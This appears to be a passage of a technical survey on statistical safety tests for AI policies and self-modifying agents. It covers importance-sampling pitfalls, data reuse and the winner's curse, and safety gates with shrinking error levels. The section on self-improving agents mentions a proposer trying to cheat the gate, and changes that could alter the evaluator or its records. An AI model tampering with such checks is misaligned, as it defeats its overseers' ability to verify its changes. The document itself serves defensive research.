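### Common harms that look like rare disasters

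Importance sampling, which reweights an old policy's records, can create this problem even when there is no rare disaster. Suppose the old policy took a certain action once in 1,000 cases, and the action causes a harm of 2 each time. The new policy always takes it, so its mean harm is 2. Records with that action get a weight of 1,000, so each counts as a harm of 2,000, and all other records get a weight of zero. The weighted data have the same distribution as the disaster example, and with 500 records the t-test passes the new policy 61% of the time. One direct trial of the new policy would reveal the harm.

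A careful tester could catch this extreme version, because the weights should average about 1 but average 0 in a sample without the action. The problem is harder to spot when a policy makes many decisions in a row, because a record's weight is the product of the ratios at each step. If the old policy chooses between two actions at random and the new one takes one of them 99% of the time, each step multiplies the weight by either 1.98 or 0.02. The largest possible weight is about 930 after ten steps and nearly 700 trillion after 50. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the variance of such estimates easily grows exponentially with the number of steps.

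These estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over all the data that might have been collected. But Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) showed in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* that choosing the policy with the higher estimate can select the worse of two policies more than half the time. They call a selection method fair if it picks the best policy at least as often as any other.

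In one example from Doroudi and colleagues, an agent moves along a chain of ten positions. A step to the left earns 1 point and sends it back to the start. A step to the right earns nothing until the agent reaches the end, where each further step to the right earns 10. One policy goes left 99% of the time, and the other goes right 99% of the time and earns almost nine times as much. They compared the two using 1,000 records from a policy that moved at random for 200 steps. The estimate for the worse policy was higher about 60% of the time. With weighted importance sampling, a common variant that accepts some bias in return for less variance, it was higher about 95% of the time. Both policies are equally far from the random one, so their weights have the same distribution. But random movement rarely reaches the end of the chain, so most of the records don't include the better policy's rewards.

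In another example, half the episodes last 2 steps and half last 80. Policy X does well in the short ones and is worth about 1.4 points per episode, while policy Y does well in the long ones and is worth about 40. The median estimates were 0.98 for X and 0.01 for Y. The weight of a long record is the product of so many ratios that it is nearly always close to zero, so the result depends on the short episodes. Doroudi and colleagues point out that users of an educational game or a chat system can leave whenever they like. A bad policy that drives them away produces short records, which this kind of estimate favours.

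The records in these examples are missing rewards, so a test that sets a lower bound on reward would tend to reject the better policy, which is wasteful but safe. If the records are missing harms instead, a bad policy looks good and the test passes it.

Doroudi and colleagues also show that selection is fair if the largest possible weights are small compared with the true difference between the policies multiplied by the square root of the number of records. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policies differ by 0.1, and the new policies again favour one of two actions 99% of the time. With a single decision per record, about 540 records satisfy the condition. With ten decisions and one reward at the end, about 120 million are needed. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so part of that number is conservative slack.

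Jiang and Li's doubly robust estimator reduces the problem. It starts from a model's prediction of how the new policy will do and uses the weighted records only to correct the model's errors. For a single decision the estimate is

(predicted value) + (weight) × (observed reward − predicted reward)

If the model is good, the large weights multiply small errors. But if the log contains no record of the action that matters, the model's guess is not corrected, and the estimate is only as good as that guess. Jiang and Li also proved that without further assumptions, no unbiased estimator can remove the variance that comes from chance events in the environment. They used normal approximations for their confidence bounds because strict bounds are usually too pessimistic. The disaster example therefore applies to their method too.

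Jiang and Li ran their experiment on Mountain Car, a simulated driving task. At first, nearly all the candidates were good, and the best results came from having no safety margin. Jiang and Li then added a check that many safety experiments lack, training candidates to perform as badly as possible and running the selection again. This time, smaller margins led to worse choices, and with 5,000 records the doubly robust estimator was at least as safe as importance sampling at the same margin.

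### Following the old policy where data are thin

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, restrict what the search may change instead of testing the result. Their method, SPIBB, counts how often the log contains each action in each situation. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy has to take that action exactly as often as the baseline, the policy that produced the log. The search can move the remaining probability to whichever well-recorded action looks best. They illustrate this with four actions:

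| Action | Estimated value | Baseline takes it | Enough records? | SPIBB takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | No | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 40% | Yes | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 30% | Yes | 70% |
| 4 | 4 | 20% | No | 20% |

An ordinary search would always take action 4, which has the highest estimate. SPIBB keeps its probability at 20% because the estimate is based on too few records. In the earlier example, where the old policy took a harmful action once in 1,000 cases, SPIBB would keep that rate. A variant lets the new policy take actions with too few records less often than the baseline, but never more often. The variant has no formal guarantee, but it was usually safer than SPIBB in experiments.

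Laroche and colleagues compared SPIBB with several other methods on a small grid where moves sometimes go astray, generating 100,000 random logs for each log size. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved on the baseline on average but sometimes produced catastrophic policies, even from large logs. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared in the log only once or twice, and the search exploited chance results in those few records. The test-based method of Thomas and colleagues from 2015 was nearly safe but stayed further from the best score. The SPIBB variant's average score beat the baseline even over its worst 1% of runs, and with large logs both versions came close to the best score.

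This comparison provides little evidence about a test at the usual confidence level. Laroche and colleagues tried ten values of δ for the test-based method and reported results for 0.9, which gave the best compromise between safety and performance. That is a confidence of only 10%, at which the t-based "lower bound" lies *above* the estimate by about 1.3 standard errors. Their version also computed bounds for eleven mixtures of the old and new policies and returned the mixture with the highest bound, instead of testing a single candidate. With δ at 0.05, it would have kept the baseline more often, which is safer but less useful. The experiment does suggest that SPIBB gets more improvement out of a small log.

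On randomly generated problems where the baseline was already close to the best policy, only SPIBB avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs. When the baseline was poor, SPIBB was too cautious with small logs, and ordinary learning did better. Laroche and colleagues also built a neural-network version for a simulated helicopter. The same situation almost never recurs there, so they counted similar situations instead. SPIBB improved on the baseline, while ordinary deep reinforcement learning did considerably worse than the baseline. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) notes that keeping a new policy close to well-recorded actions has since become a common strategy for learning from logs.

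SPIBB's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. With probability 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the baseline by no more than an allowance ζ, which shrinks as the threshold rises. On the grid, with δ at 5% and a threshold of 20 records, Laroche and colleagues' formula gives an allowance of more than 125, although no policy can score above 1. An allowance of 0.1 would require about 33 million records of each action in each position, if the estimated gain is negligible. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) cites a tighter formula, but it still gives more than 40 at a threshold of 20. Engelen and colleagues observe that researchers commonly set the threshold by hand instead of using the sample size the theory requires. Most of the guarantees also need an environment with a finite number of situations.

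Engelen and colleagues need less data because they use known structure. For example, if a robot slips with the same probability on every tile of a floor, they can pool the records from all the tiles into a single estimate. They also remove actions that can't be part of the best policy whatever the unknown probabilities are. In their experiments, these steps cut the data needed for the same guarantee by several orders of magnitude. The savings depend on the assumed structure being correct, since pooling the records would hide a tile that is more slippery than the others.

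A threshold set by hand also doesn't protect against rare *outcomes*, only against actions that the baseline seldom took. Suppose the log contains 500 records of an action that leads to disaster once in 1,000 times. The count is far above a threshold of 20, so SPIBB treats the action as well understood. In 61% of such logs no disaster appears, and the search may then choose the action with no limit on how often.

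*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) raises a broader objection to SPIBB, which assumes that the baseline is safe and guarantees only approximate improvement on it. This does not limit how often the new policy reaches a dangerous state. The paper adds a shield, a filter that removes risky actions before the search begins. The shield puts a confidence interval around the probability of every transition, calculates the worst case these intervals allow, and blocks any action whose worst-case risk is too high. On four benchmark problems, adding the shield to SPIBB prevented unsafe policies in most cases and improved both average and worst-case performance, especially with little data.

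The shield can block the disaster policy even when no disaster appears in the log, because its designers must list in advance which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. With 500 records of the action, the interval for the disaster's probability extends at least 6 percentage points above the estimate, so a shield with a 1% limit on risk would block the action. It would also block a perfectly safe action for which the designers had listed the same possible disaster. The intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality, and narrowing the margin to one in 2,000 would take more than 7 million records. Galesloot and colleagues chose that inequality for its simplicity and note that other methods may give tighter intervals.

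## Choosing or revising a candidate with the test's own data

The false-pass guarantee covers a candidate that the developer fixed before drawing the test data. A developer can unintentionally lose this guarantee by testing 100 saved versions of a model and releasing the one with the best result, or by watching a candidate fail, changing the training and running the same test again. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, observe that people rarely use held-out test data only once. Any reuse that affects the choice of candidate requires new data or a correction.

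### The winner's curse

If 20 unsafe candidates are right at the limit and each is tested independently at δ = 5%, at least one passes 64% of the time. With 100 candidates, at least one passes 99.4% of the time, because the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The developer then releases a candidate that passed only because its sample happened to contain unusually little harm.

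Banerjee (2026), in *A Leakage Bound for Confidence Sets after Black-Box Selection*, simulated the effect with 50 quantities whose true averages were all zero. Each run drew 400 measurements of every quantity, selected the quantity with the highest sample average and computed an ordinary 95% confidence interval for it from the same data. The interval contained the true value only 28% of the time. This matches the exact probability, 0.975^50, because the interval misses whenever any of the 50 sample averages exceeds zero by more than 1.96 standard errors. The highest sample average is too high by about 0.11 on average, more than twice its standard error of 0.05.

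Candidates from a single training run are usually more alike than these 50 quantities. They tend to fail on the same prompts, so their errors are correlated, and 100 copies of one model would all pass or all fail. The curse is also weaker when one candidate is clearly the best, since it would win regardless of the noise, and strongest when several are about equally good and luck decides between them. Wei (2026) warns in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* that intervals designed for a fixed policy may fail when the same data were also used to choose the policy, particularly when several policies tie for best.

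Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, found the same problem with routers, policies that decide which of several language models answers each request. The operator wants proof that, say, 95% of requests will cost no more than a fixed budget. In a stress test, every router slightly exceeded the allowed share of over-budget requests, so any pass was false. A test at δ = 5% with no correction for the search passed at least one router in 26% of runs with 32 routers, 67% with 128 and 100% with 1,024. Independent errors would give about these figures if each router had a 0.9% chance of passing. The test was therefore much stricter than the 5% limit required for any one router, but trying many routers still raised the chance of a false pass far above 5%. With the correction, the highest false-pass rate was 0.8%.

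In another of their simulations, all 32 candidates were unsafe, and a rule that did not correct for the search passed one in about 10% of runs. Here too, the rate was low mostly because the bound was loose. A test that passes a candidate right at the limit exactly 5% of the time would pass at least one of 32 such candidates in about 80% of runs if their errors were independent.

### What splitting costs

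Splitting the data into independent parts, as the Seldonian algorithms do, removes the problem. In Banerjee's simulation, coverage returned to 95% when half the data was used to pick the winner and the other half to compute the interval.

Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for the test, and halving the sample widens a typical margin of error by about 40%. Bourigault and Bourigault compared splitting with a method that used all the data both to choose a candidate and to test it, then corrected for the search. Splitting needed 1.4 to 1.9 times as much data in their simulations, and 1.6 to 2.1 times as much in a study of how many tokens language models generate per request, where both methods succeeded.

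On RouterBench, which records the cost and performance of five language models on 36,481 prompts, splitting the data meant that 6.6 to 11 times as much was needed. The smaller sample alone can't explain a gap that large. The router chosen on the selection half was often only just inside the limit, so the test on the other half couldn't certify it, and the success rate stayed near 40% over a range of sample sizes. A search with padding, like the one in the Seldonian algorithms, might have needed less data.

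Splitting also pays for only one test. If the candidate fails, the next one needs fresh data or one of the corrections below.

### Paying for a whole list

A developer who can list K candidates in advance may use simultaneous bounds instead of splitting the data. Testing each candidate at level δ/K is enough, whether or not the errors are independent, because the chances of a false pass add up to at most δ.

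With the extra strictness, the margin and the number of trials grow slowly as the list of candidates gets longer. The margin in Hoeffding's inequality is proportional to √ln(1/δ), so at δ = 5% it is 1.6 times as wide for a list of 100 candidates as for one candidate, and 2.4 times as wide for a list of a million. The test that requires a clean record at a limit of 1% needs 299 trials for one candidate, 757 for a list of 100, and 1,673 for a list of a million.

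Bourigault and Bourigault proved that some problems require this logarithmic growth. In their main example, a log contains K actions, each of which appears in one record out of W, and at most one of the actions is safe. Any valid test with a good chance of finding the safe action needs roughly

W × u × log(K/δ) / γ²

records, up to a constant factor. Here u is the failure rate that the limit allows, and γ is how far the safe action's failure rate lies below it. Going from 32 candidates to a million multiplies the requirement by 2.6, while halving γ multiplies it by four. A developer short of data therefore gains more from a candidate well inside the limit than from a shorter list.

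The number of records needed also grew with the length of the list when candidates overlapped. In a simulation where all the routers shared the same five models, a list of 2 routers needed about 15,000 records and a list of 125 needed about 27,000. The correction counts duplicates as separate candidates, so a list of 125 that contained only five distinct routers needed about 26,000 records, although those five alone needed 18,000.

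The details recorded in the log can matter more than the number of candidates. Suppose the testers have only a score that identifies the model when a request stayed within the budget and is zero when it didn't. They can't tell which model produced each of the rare failures, so they have to find the safe router from small differences among thousands of successes. On RouterBench, with 32 routers and a 95% requirement, a bound computed from this score needed 26,700 requests to certify a router nine times out of ten. The same type of bound computed from labelled failures needed 1,900. With 3,640 requests, the bound from labelled failures certified a router in every run, and the chosen routers had an average quality score of 0.607, close to the best possible 0.614. With the other bound, the testers almost always had to fall back on a cheap default router, which had a quality score of 0.305.

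The list has to contain every candidate the search could have chosen, including those it never examined. This is impractical for a neural network. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, and a clean-record test would need about a trillion trials to cover them all.

### Choosing by the bound itself

Correcting for the number of candidates makes error margins wider than necessary when a few estimates determine all the candidates' errors. In *Policy Learning with Confidence*, Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025) divide a budget among social programmes. There are infinitely many ways to divide it, but with eight programmes only eight estimates can be wrong. Their method simulates the largest error, measured in standard errors, across all possible divisions, and uses the 95th percentile of that error as the standard-error multiplier for every bound.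 In their example, the multiplier is about 3.2 for infinitely many divisions, roughly twice the 1.65 for a single division fixed in advance.

The method then picks the policy with the highest lower bound and reports that bound, which remains valid because the bounds are simultaneous. For a measure of harm, the developer would instead pick the candidate with the lowest upper bound.

In one example, Chernozhukov and colleagues use estimates of the benefit that each dollar of public spending brings to adults over 25. The highest estimate is $1.39, but its standard error is 1.11, so the lower bound is −2.14. Choosing the programme with the highest estimate would put the whole budget there. Their method instead puts 97% into a Medicaid programme with an estimate of 1.16 and a standard error of 0.04, and most of the rest into job training. The lower bound for this mix is 1.04.

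Among programmes aimed at younger people, the two with the highest estimated returns have estimates of 1.84 and 1.43, both imprecise. The method splits the money about equally between them. This lowers the estimated return from 1.84 to 1.64 but raises the lower bound from 0.48 to 0.76, because the errors in the two estimates partly cancel.

These bounds assume that the estimates are approximately normal, an assumption that can fail for skewed data. Chernozhukov and colleagues also worked out the standard errors from published intervals and treated the programmes' errors as independent, so the dollar figures are illustrations, and the logic of the method doesn't depend on them.

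### Mixtures of candidates

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea of a list to very large families. Before seeing the data, the developer spreads a total weight of 1 over all the candidates. This weighting is the prior. After seeing the data, the developer may choose any other weighting, called the posterior, and deploy it as a mixture: for each request, the system draws a candidate at random according to the posterior. The bound holds for every possible posterior at once. Its price depends on D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. In one standard version, which Bourigault and Bourigault include in their comparisons, a mixture with no failures in n trials has a failure rate of at most

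(D + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

Suppose there are a million candidates with equal prior weights, and n is 10,000. Putting all the weight on one candidate gives D = ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, and a bound of 0.22%. This is a little worse than the 0.17% from testing the whole list at δ/K. If 100,000 of the candidates have clean records and the developer weights them equally, D is ln(10), or 2.3, and the bound falls to 0.11%. The bound depends on how selective the developer was, so spreading the weight over a large group of good candidates adds little to it.

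Because the bound holds for every posterior, the developer can use it as the training objective. An optimizer adjusts the weights to minimize the bound, and the final value is a valid certificate from the same data. Although this optimizes directly for the test, it is statistically sound as long as the prior does not depend on those data.

The certificate covers only the mixture's average, so individual members can be much worse. A mixture of 100,000 candidates with an average failure rate of 0.1% could contain 100 that fail every time. Mixing doesn't remove the winner's curse either. In an extreme example from Bourigault and Bourigault, 10,000 actions each succeed half the time, and a log holds 10,000 records of randomly chosen actions. About 1,840 actions will appear exactly once and succeed. A mixture of these has a perfect record in the log but a 50% success rate in use. The log seems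 to cover the mixture well, because its importance weights are only about 5.4, but a valid bound has to allow for the weights of the individual policies, which are 10,000.

### Correcting for a known selection rule

If the developer can state exactly how they used the data to choose the winning candidate, the test can correct for that selection rule alone. This method, called conditional selective inference, compares the winner's score with the scores expected of a candidate chosen by that rule, rather than those expected of any candidate.

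Suppose several candidates have independent, normally distributed estimates of harm with a standard error of 0.05, and the developer always picks the lowest. The winner's estimate is −0.15, three standard errors below the limit of zero. A candidate chosen in advance, with true harm at the limit, would score this low 0.13% of the time, so the winner passes an ordinary test. The corrected test is restricted to cases in which the winner scores below the runner-up. If the runner-up scored −0.05, a candidate at the limit that scored below it would reach −0.15 or lower 0.9% of the time, so the winner still passes at δ = 5%. If the runner-up scored −0.14, that probability is 53%, and the winner fails.

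The correction is small when the winner is far ahead and large when the candidates are close, which is when luck is most likely to have decided the result. It also requires a selection rule that can be written as a formula. Banerjee points out that many real rules can't be, because they are random or proprietary, or because an analyst looked at the data several times while choosing. Training a large neural network on the test data would be at least as hard to describe.

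### Blurring the selection with noise

Another approach is to limit how much any single record can affect the choice. A randomized selection procedure is ε-stable if changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. The definition comes from differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. The same limit keeps the selection from fitting the test sample too closely.

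Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *SNPL* (safe noisy policy learning), a successor to their method for threshold policies. The algorithm computes a confidence bound for each policy on the full data, adds random noise to the bounds and keeps up to a fixed number of policies whose noisy bounds look good enough. It then computes simultaneous bounds for this shortlist, without noise but at a slightly stricter error level, and returns the policy with the largest estimated gain among those that pass. With their settings, the error level tightens from 10% to about 8.1%, but the bounds have to cover only 10 policies instead of 2,949.

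One test of SNPL used records from a technology company that was deciding which users should get text messages. The policy had to improve user retention without raising message costs by more than half. With 12,000 records and bounds that are valid at any sample size, SNPL succeeded in finding a policy that passed in 99.3% of runs. Splitting the data and correcting for the whole list each succeeded in no more than 34% of runs. None of these methods passed an unsafe policy in this comparison.

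The noise probably contributed little to the success. By the paper's formulas and settings, the noise at 12,000 records had a typical size of about 29, while the outcomes being compared lie between 0 and 1. Noise that large makes the shortlist nearly a random draw. The shortlist worked because Cho and colleagues had already used most of the company's 1.2 million records to build a list of good policies, so almost any ten of them were worth testing. A developer who picked ten at random in advance would probably have done about as well.

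On artificial data, SNPL found a passing policy in 19% to 23% of runs, compared with 54% to 63% for the correction over the whole list. Less noise would improve the shortlist but require a larger correction to the error level.

Banerjee's leakage bound measures this trade-off for any selection procedure, including one that nobody can describe. It says that

(chance that the winner's bound is wrong) ≤ δ + leakage

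The leakage is how much the probabilities of different test samples shift once someone knows which candidate won. Splitting the data makes the leakage zero. In general it is at most √(I/2), where I is the mutual information between the winner and the test data, a standard measure of how much one reveals about the other. Banerjee also proved that no smaller penalty works for every procedure.

The formula based on I is very demanding as a practical certificate, because the choice must reveal less than a hundredth of a bit about the test data to keep the extra error below 5 percentage points. In the simulation with 50 quantities, Banerjee added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the averages before picking the winner. This raised coverage from 28% to 93%. The interval was therefore wrong 7% of the time, but the formula guarantees only that it is wrong at most 75% of the time. Banerjee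 says the bound isn't meant to be precise in this example. The noise was five times the standard error, so in a real search it would hide most of the differences the developer wanted to find.

### How much feedback gives away

Counting gives a much better result when the developer gets only simple answers from the test. Dwork and colleagues proved that if the test data can affect the choice only through a message with M possible values, the chance of a false pass is at most M × δ. Each possible message leads to one candidate, whatever the rest of the test data looks like, so the developer is in effect choosing from a list of M candidates. If the search uses random numbers, the argument works for each possible set of them.

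A developer who keeps retrying can therefore need only a small correction. Suppose the only feedback is "pass" or "fail", and the search stops at the first pass. Every answer before that is "fail", so the second candidate is whatever the search produces after one failure, the third is whatever it produces after two, and so on. This list doesn't depend on the test data, which determine only how far down the list the search gets. So K attempts multiply the error level by K, and testing each candidate at δ/K brings the overall level back to δ.

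The number of possible candidates can grow exponentially when each answer changes the direction of the search. If the developer asks whether version A had fewer failures than version B, and the next question depends on the answer, there are two possible paths after one answer and 2^20, or about a million, after 20. Each may end at a different candidate. A developer who followed only one path still has to account for all of them, because different test data would have led down another.

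The table applies this to the clean-record test with a limit of 1% and δ = 5%.

| Feedback from the test data | Possible candidates | Clean trials needed | Chance that a model with a 0.1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 299 | 74% |
| Up to 20 attempts, stopping at the first pass | 20 | 597 | 55% |
| 100 answers, at most two of them "yes" | 5,051 | 1,147 | 32% |
| 20 answers that all steer the search | 1,048,576 | 1,678 | 19% |

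Each further yes-or-no answer used to steer the search doubles the number of possible paths and adds 69 clean trials to the number required. A score with 1,000 possible values carries about as much information as ten such answers, so it adds about 690. If the developer can read the failed prompts, there are too many possible messages for this counting method to help, and the candidate has to be tested on fresh data.

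As the third row shows, if nearly all the answers are "no", few sequences of answers are possible, even over a long series. Dwork and colleagues based an algorithm called SparseValidate on this fact. It lets the developer ask any yes-or-no questions about the holdout set (the data kept back for testing) until the answer has been "yes" a fixed number of times. A careful developer who phrases the questions so that "yes" means "this result doesn't hold up" can check many results on the same data.

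### A holdout set that developers can reuse

Dwork and colleagues also showed how quickly ordinary reuse can make a holdout score misleading. In their experiment, an analyst tries to predict a yes-or-no label from 10,000 attributes, using 10,000 training records and a holdout set of the same size. All the values are random, so no classifier can be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. The analyst keeps an attribute only if its correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets and exceeds one standard error in each. About 500 attributes meet this condition by chance. The classifier adds these up, each multiplied by the sign of its correlation, and scores over 63% on the holdout set.

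Each attribute passed the holdout check because it correlates with the label in the holdout set by chance, at about 0.015. Together, 500 of these attributes shift the classifier's total by about 7.6 in the right direction, against a random spread of 22, which is enough for 63% accuracy on the holdout set. On fresh data the accuracy is 50%. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation and the bootstrap wouldn't have fixed this, because the analyst would still be using the same data to choose the attributes and to judge the classifier.

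Their remedy, Thresholdout, answers the analyst's questions without giving direct access to the holdout set. For each question, such as how accurate a classifier is, it compares the answer on the training data with the answer on the holdout data. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout answer with some noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. It also adds a little noise to the threshold, which makes it harder to work out the holdout values from repeated questions.

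With Thresholdout, the analyst's accuracy estimates were off by at most about 0.04, the size of the threshold. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label, the protection against chance patterns didn't stop the analyst from finding a good classifier.

In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided the number of overfitted results grows more slowly than the square of that size. But the constants are so large that for 1,000 questions, ten overfitted results and answers accurate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 69 million holdout records. About 2,100 would be enough if the analyst had written down all 1,000 questions in advance. Dwork and colleagues used much weaker settings in their experiment and say that the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use. At a practical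 size, the evidence for Thresholdout therefore comes from the experiment, and a developer who needs a strict 5% guarantee would do better with a fixed list of questions or a fresh test set.

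## A long series of candidates at the same gate

A developer who draws new test data for every attempt avoids the problems of reusing one test set. Each test keeps its error level, but the chance of at least one false pass grows with the number of attempts. If the developer keeps submitting a candidate right at the limit to a 5% test, with fresh data each time, the candidate passes within 14 attempts with probability 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%.

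The problem is most pressing for agents that improve themselves. Such an agent is often a fixed language model inside a harness, the prompts, notes, tools and rules that tell the model how to work. The agent proposes changes to its harness. A safety test, called the gate, is applied to each change in turn, and only the changes that pass are kept. Nobody knows in advance how many changes the agent will propose.

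### Error levels that shrink

The gate can become stricter at each attempt, so that the error levels add up to δ however long the series lasts. A common schedule gives attempt k the level

δ_k = 6δ / (π²k²)

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so these levels add up to δ. The table applies the schedule to the clean-record test with a limit of 1% and δ = 5%.

| Attempt | Error level | Clean trials needed | Chance that a model with a 0.1% failure rate passes |
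|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 348 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.030% | 806 | 45% |
| 100 | 0.00030% | 1,265 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 0.0000030% | 1,723 | 18% |

The error level falls by a factor of 100 in each row, but the test needs only about 458 more trials.

Other schedules divide the same total differently. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, uses δ / (3.39 × k × ln²(k + 1)), which shrinks more slowly and is about ten times as large at attempt 1,000. Sengupta points out that with 2 in place of 3.39, the levels would add up to 1.69δ, so a nominal 5% guarantee would really be 8.5%.

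### Stopping a test early

A developer who checks the results as they arrive and stops as soon as the bound looks good gets an extra chance of a false pass with each check. A confidence sequence prevents this by giving a bound for each sample size, all of which hold simultaneously, so the developer may stop at any point.

One way to build such a test is to bet against the claim that the candidate is unsafe. The bettor's wealth starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, after each clean trial and by 0.1 after each failure. If the model's failure rate is exactly 1%, these bets are fair, because the average multiplier is 0.99 × 1.00909 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. If the failure rate is higher, the bets lose on average. By Ville's inequality, wealth that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The gate can therefore pass the candidate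 whenever wealth reaches 20, with an error level of 5%.

This takes 332 clean trials in a row, or 587 trials if one of them fails. The tests with a fixed sample size needed 299 and 473, so being able to stop at any time requires more trials. At attempt k of a series, the wealth has to reach 1/δ_k instead of 20.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) combines these tools into a gate for systems that modify themselves. The name refers to Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are rarely available for systems that learn from noisy data, so Wu and colleagues accept a statistical certificate instead.

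The theorem shows that the probability of ever adopting a change that violates the criterion is at most δ if two conditions hold. First, the gate must set each level δ_k before it receives attempt k's data, and the levels must add up to at most δ. Second, whatever happened in earlier attempts, a violating change must pass attempt k with probability at most δ_k.

The proof uses the fact that the chance of at least one of several events happening is never more than the sum of their chances, which here is at most δ. The attempts don't have to be independent, so the agent may study all its earlier results before proposing the next change. The bound applies even to a proposer trying to cheat the gate, as long as the second condition holds.

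In the paper, a change violates the criterion if it does not improve on the current version's average score. The same proof works if "violates" means that the harm g is above zero.

The conditions also require developers to count failed and interrupted attempts and not to reset the count to 1 after a restart. A change must not be able to alter the evaluator or the record of how much of δ the gate has used. If the gate protects its evaluator and records in this way and measures the same score throughout, then with probability at least 1 − δ the system never gets worse on that score.

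A gate that tolerates small losses does not have this last property. If each accepted change may be up to 2 points worse than the version before it, the system could be 20 points worse after ten changes, even if the gate makes no mistakes. Wu and colleagues credit earlier research on medical software with describing this drift, known as "bio-creep". Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, compares protected abilities with a fixed reference version and shows that the tolerated losses add up each time the developer replaces the reference. But if the reference never changes, the gate can miss the loss of later gains. Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, give the example of a skill that rises from a 30% success rate to 90% and then falls to 26%. The gate accepts the fall because the final version is still within 5 points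 of the original reference. Ma and Wu therefore update the reference whenever the test shows that the new version is at least as good.

Wu and colleagues tested their gate on a numerical task with known answers, in 2,000 simulated series of 40 rounds. A rule that kept any change that scored better on eight sample tasks adopted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of the series. Their gate never adopted one, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary test that kept the level at 5% for every attempt, instead of shrinking it, also made no errors, needed fewer evaluations than their gate and ended with a slightly better system.

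In a second set of simulations, the shrinking levels reduced the share of series with errors from between 3% and 4% to 0.2% or less. Nearly all the errors they prevented were accepted changes that had no effect, and the stricter gate also accepted fewer useful changes. By the tenth attempt, with at most 512 measurements, its chance of accepting a modest improvement was 4.6%, compared with 28.7% at a constant 5% level. No test at the stricter level could have exceeded 14.6% with the same data. The simulations therefore support the theorem, but they give little reason to use shrinking levels when most proposals are harmless.

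### Can a strict gate keep passing good changes?

Shrinking levels make it steadily harder for good changes to pass. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, no gate that classifies candidates by measured features can keep the sum of its false-pass probabilities finite while the sum of its true-pass probabilities grows without limit. The first condition keeps the total risk bounded, and the second means that good changes never stop getting through.

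The reason is that safe and unsafe candidates produce overlapping measurements. To reduce false passes, the gate has to demand more extreme results, and safe candidates seldom produce those either. In the proof,

(true-pass probability) ≤ C × (false-pass probability)^β

where C and β depend on the overlap and β is less than 1. If the error levels fall as 1/k² and β is above one half, the true-pass probabilities fall faster than 1/k, and their sum is finite.

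The theorem assumes that any measurement a safe candidate can produce, an unsafe one can produce too, and that both distributions stay the same from one attempt to the next. It also assumes that the error levels fall at least as fast as 1/k^p for some p above 1. Scrivens acknowledges that a slower schedule such as 1/(k ln²k) can avoid the result, and Sengupta's schedule is of this kind.

For schedules like that, Scrivens's second result caps the number of true passes in a limited series. If the false-pass probabilities over a million attempts add up to 1, the best possible gate would pass about 87 candidates, even if every candidate were safe. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a gate based on proofs. If the false-pass probabilities may add up to only 5%, the same formula gives about eight passes.

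The ceiling of 87 assumes that the average measurements of safe and unsafe candidates lie one standard deviation apart. When the measurement is a test score and the overlap comes from sampling noise, more test data increase that distance. Sixteen times as much data per candidate would raise the distance to four standard deviations and the ceiling to about 226,000. Scrivens says that the ceiling holds even if the distributions change, but the formula applies one fixed trade-off between true and false passes to every attempt, so it describes a gate whose evidence never improves.

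Wu and colleagues prove a related bound on how often a perfect model can pass when each test provides limited evidence. Suppose every test has only 299 trials. A perfect model always produces 299 clean trials, and a model right at the limit does so 5% of the time, so even the best possible result is only about 20 times as likely for the perfect model. The perfect model's chance of passing attempt k is therefore at most about 20 × δ_k. Over an endless series with δ = 5%, these upper bounds add up to about 1, so the gate can be expected to pass at most about one perfect model.

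The limit disappears if the tests are allowed to grow slightly with each attempt. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient sample size in a test based on Hoeffding's inequality. For an improvement of 10 percentage points, an 80% chance of acceptance and a level of δ/[k(k + 1)] at attempt k, it gives about 2,000 paired measurements at the first attempt and about 9,300 at the millionth. The gate could continue to accept at least 80% of such improvements indefinitely, and its chance of ever making a false pass would stay below 5%.

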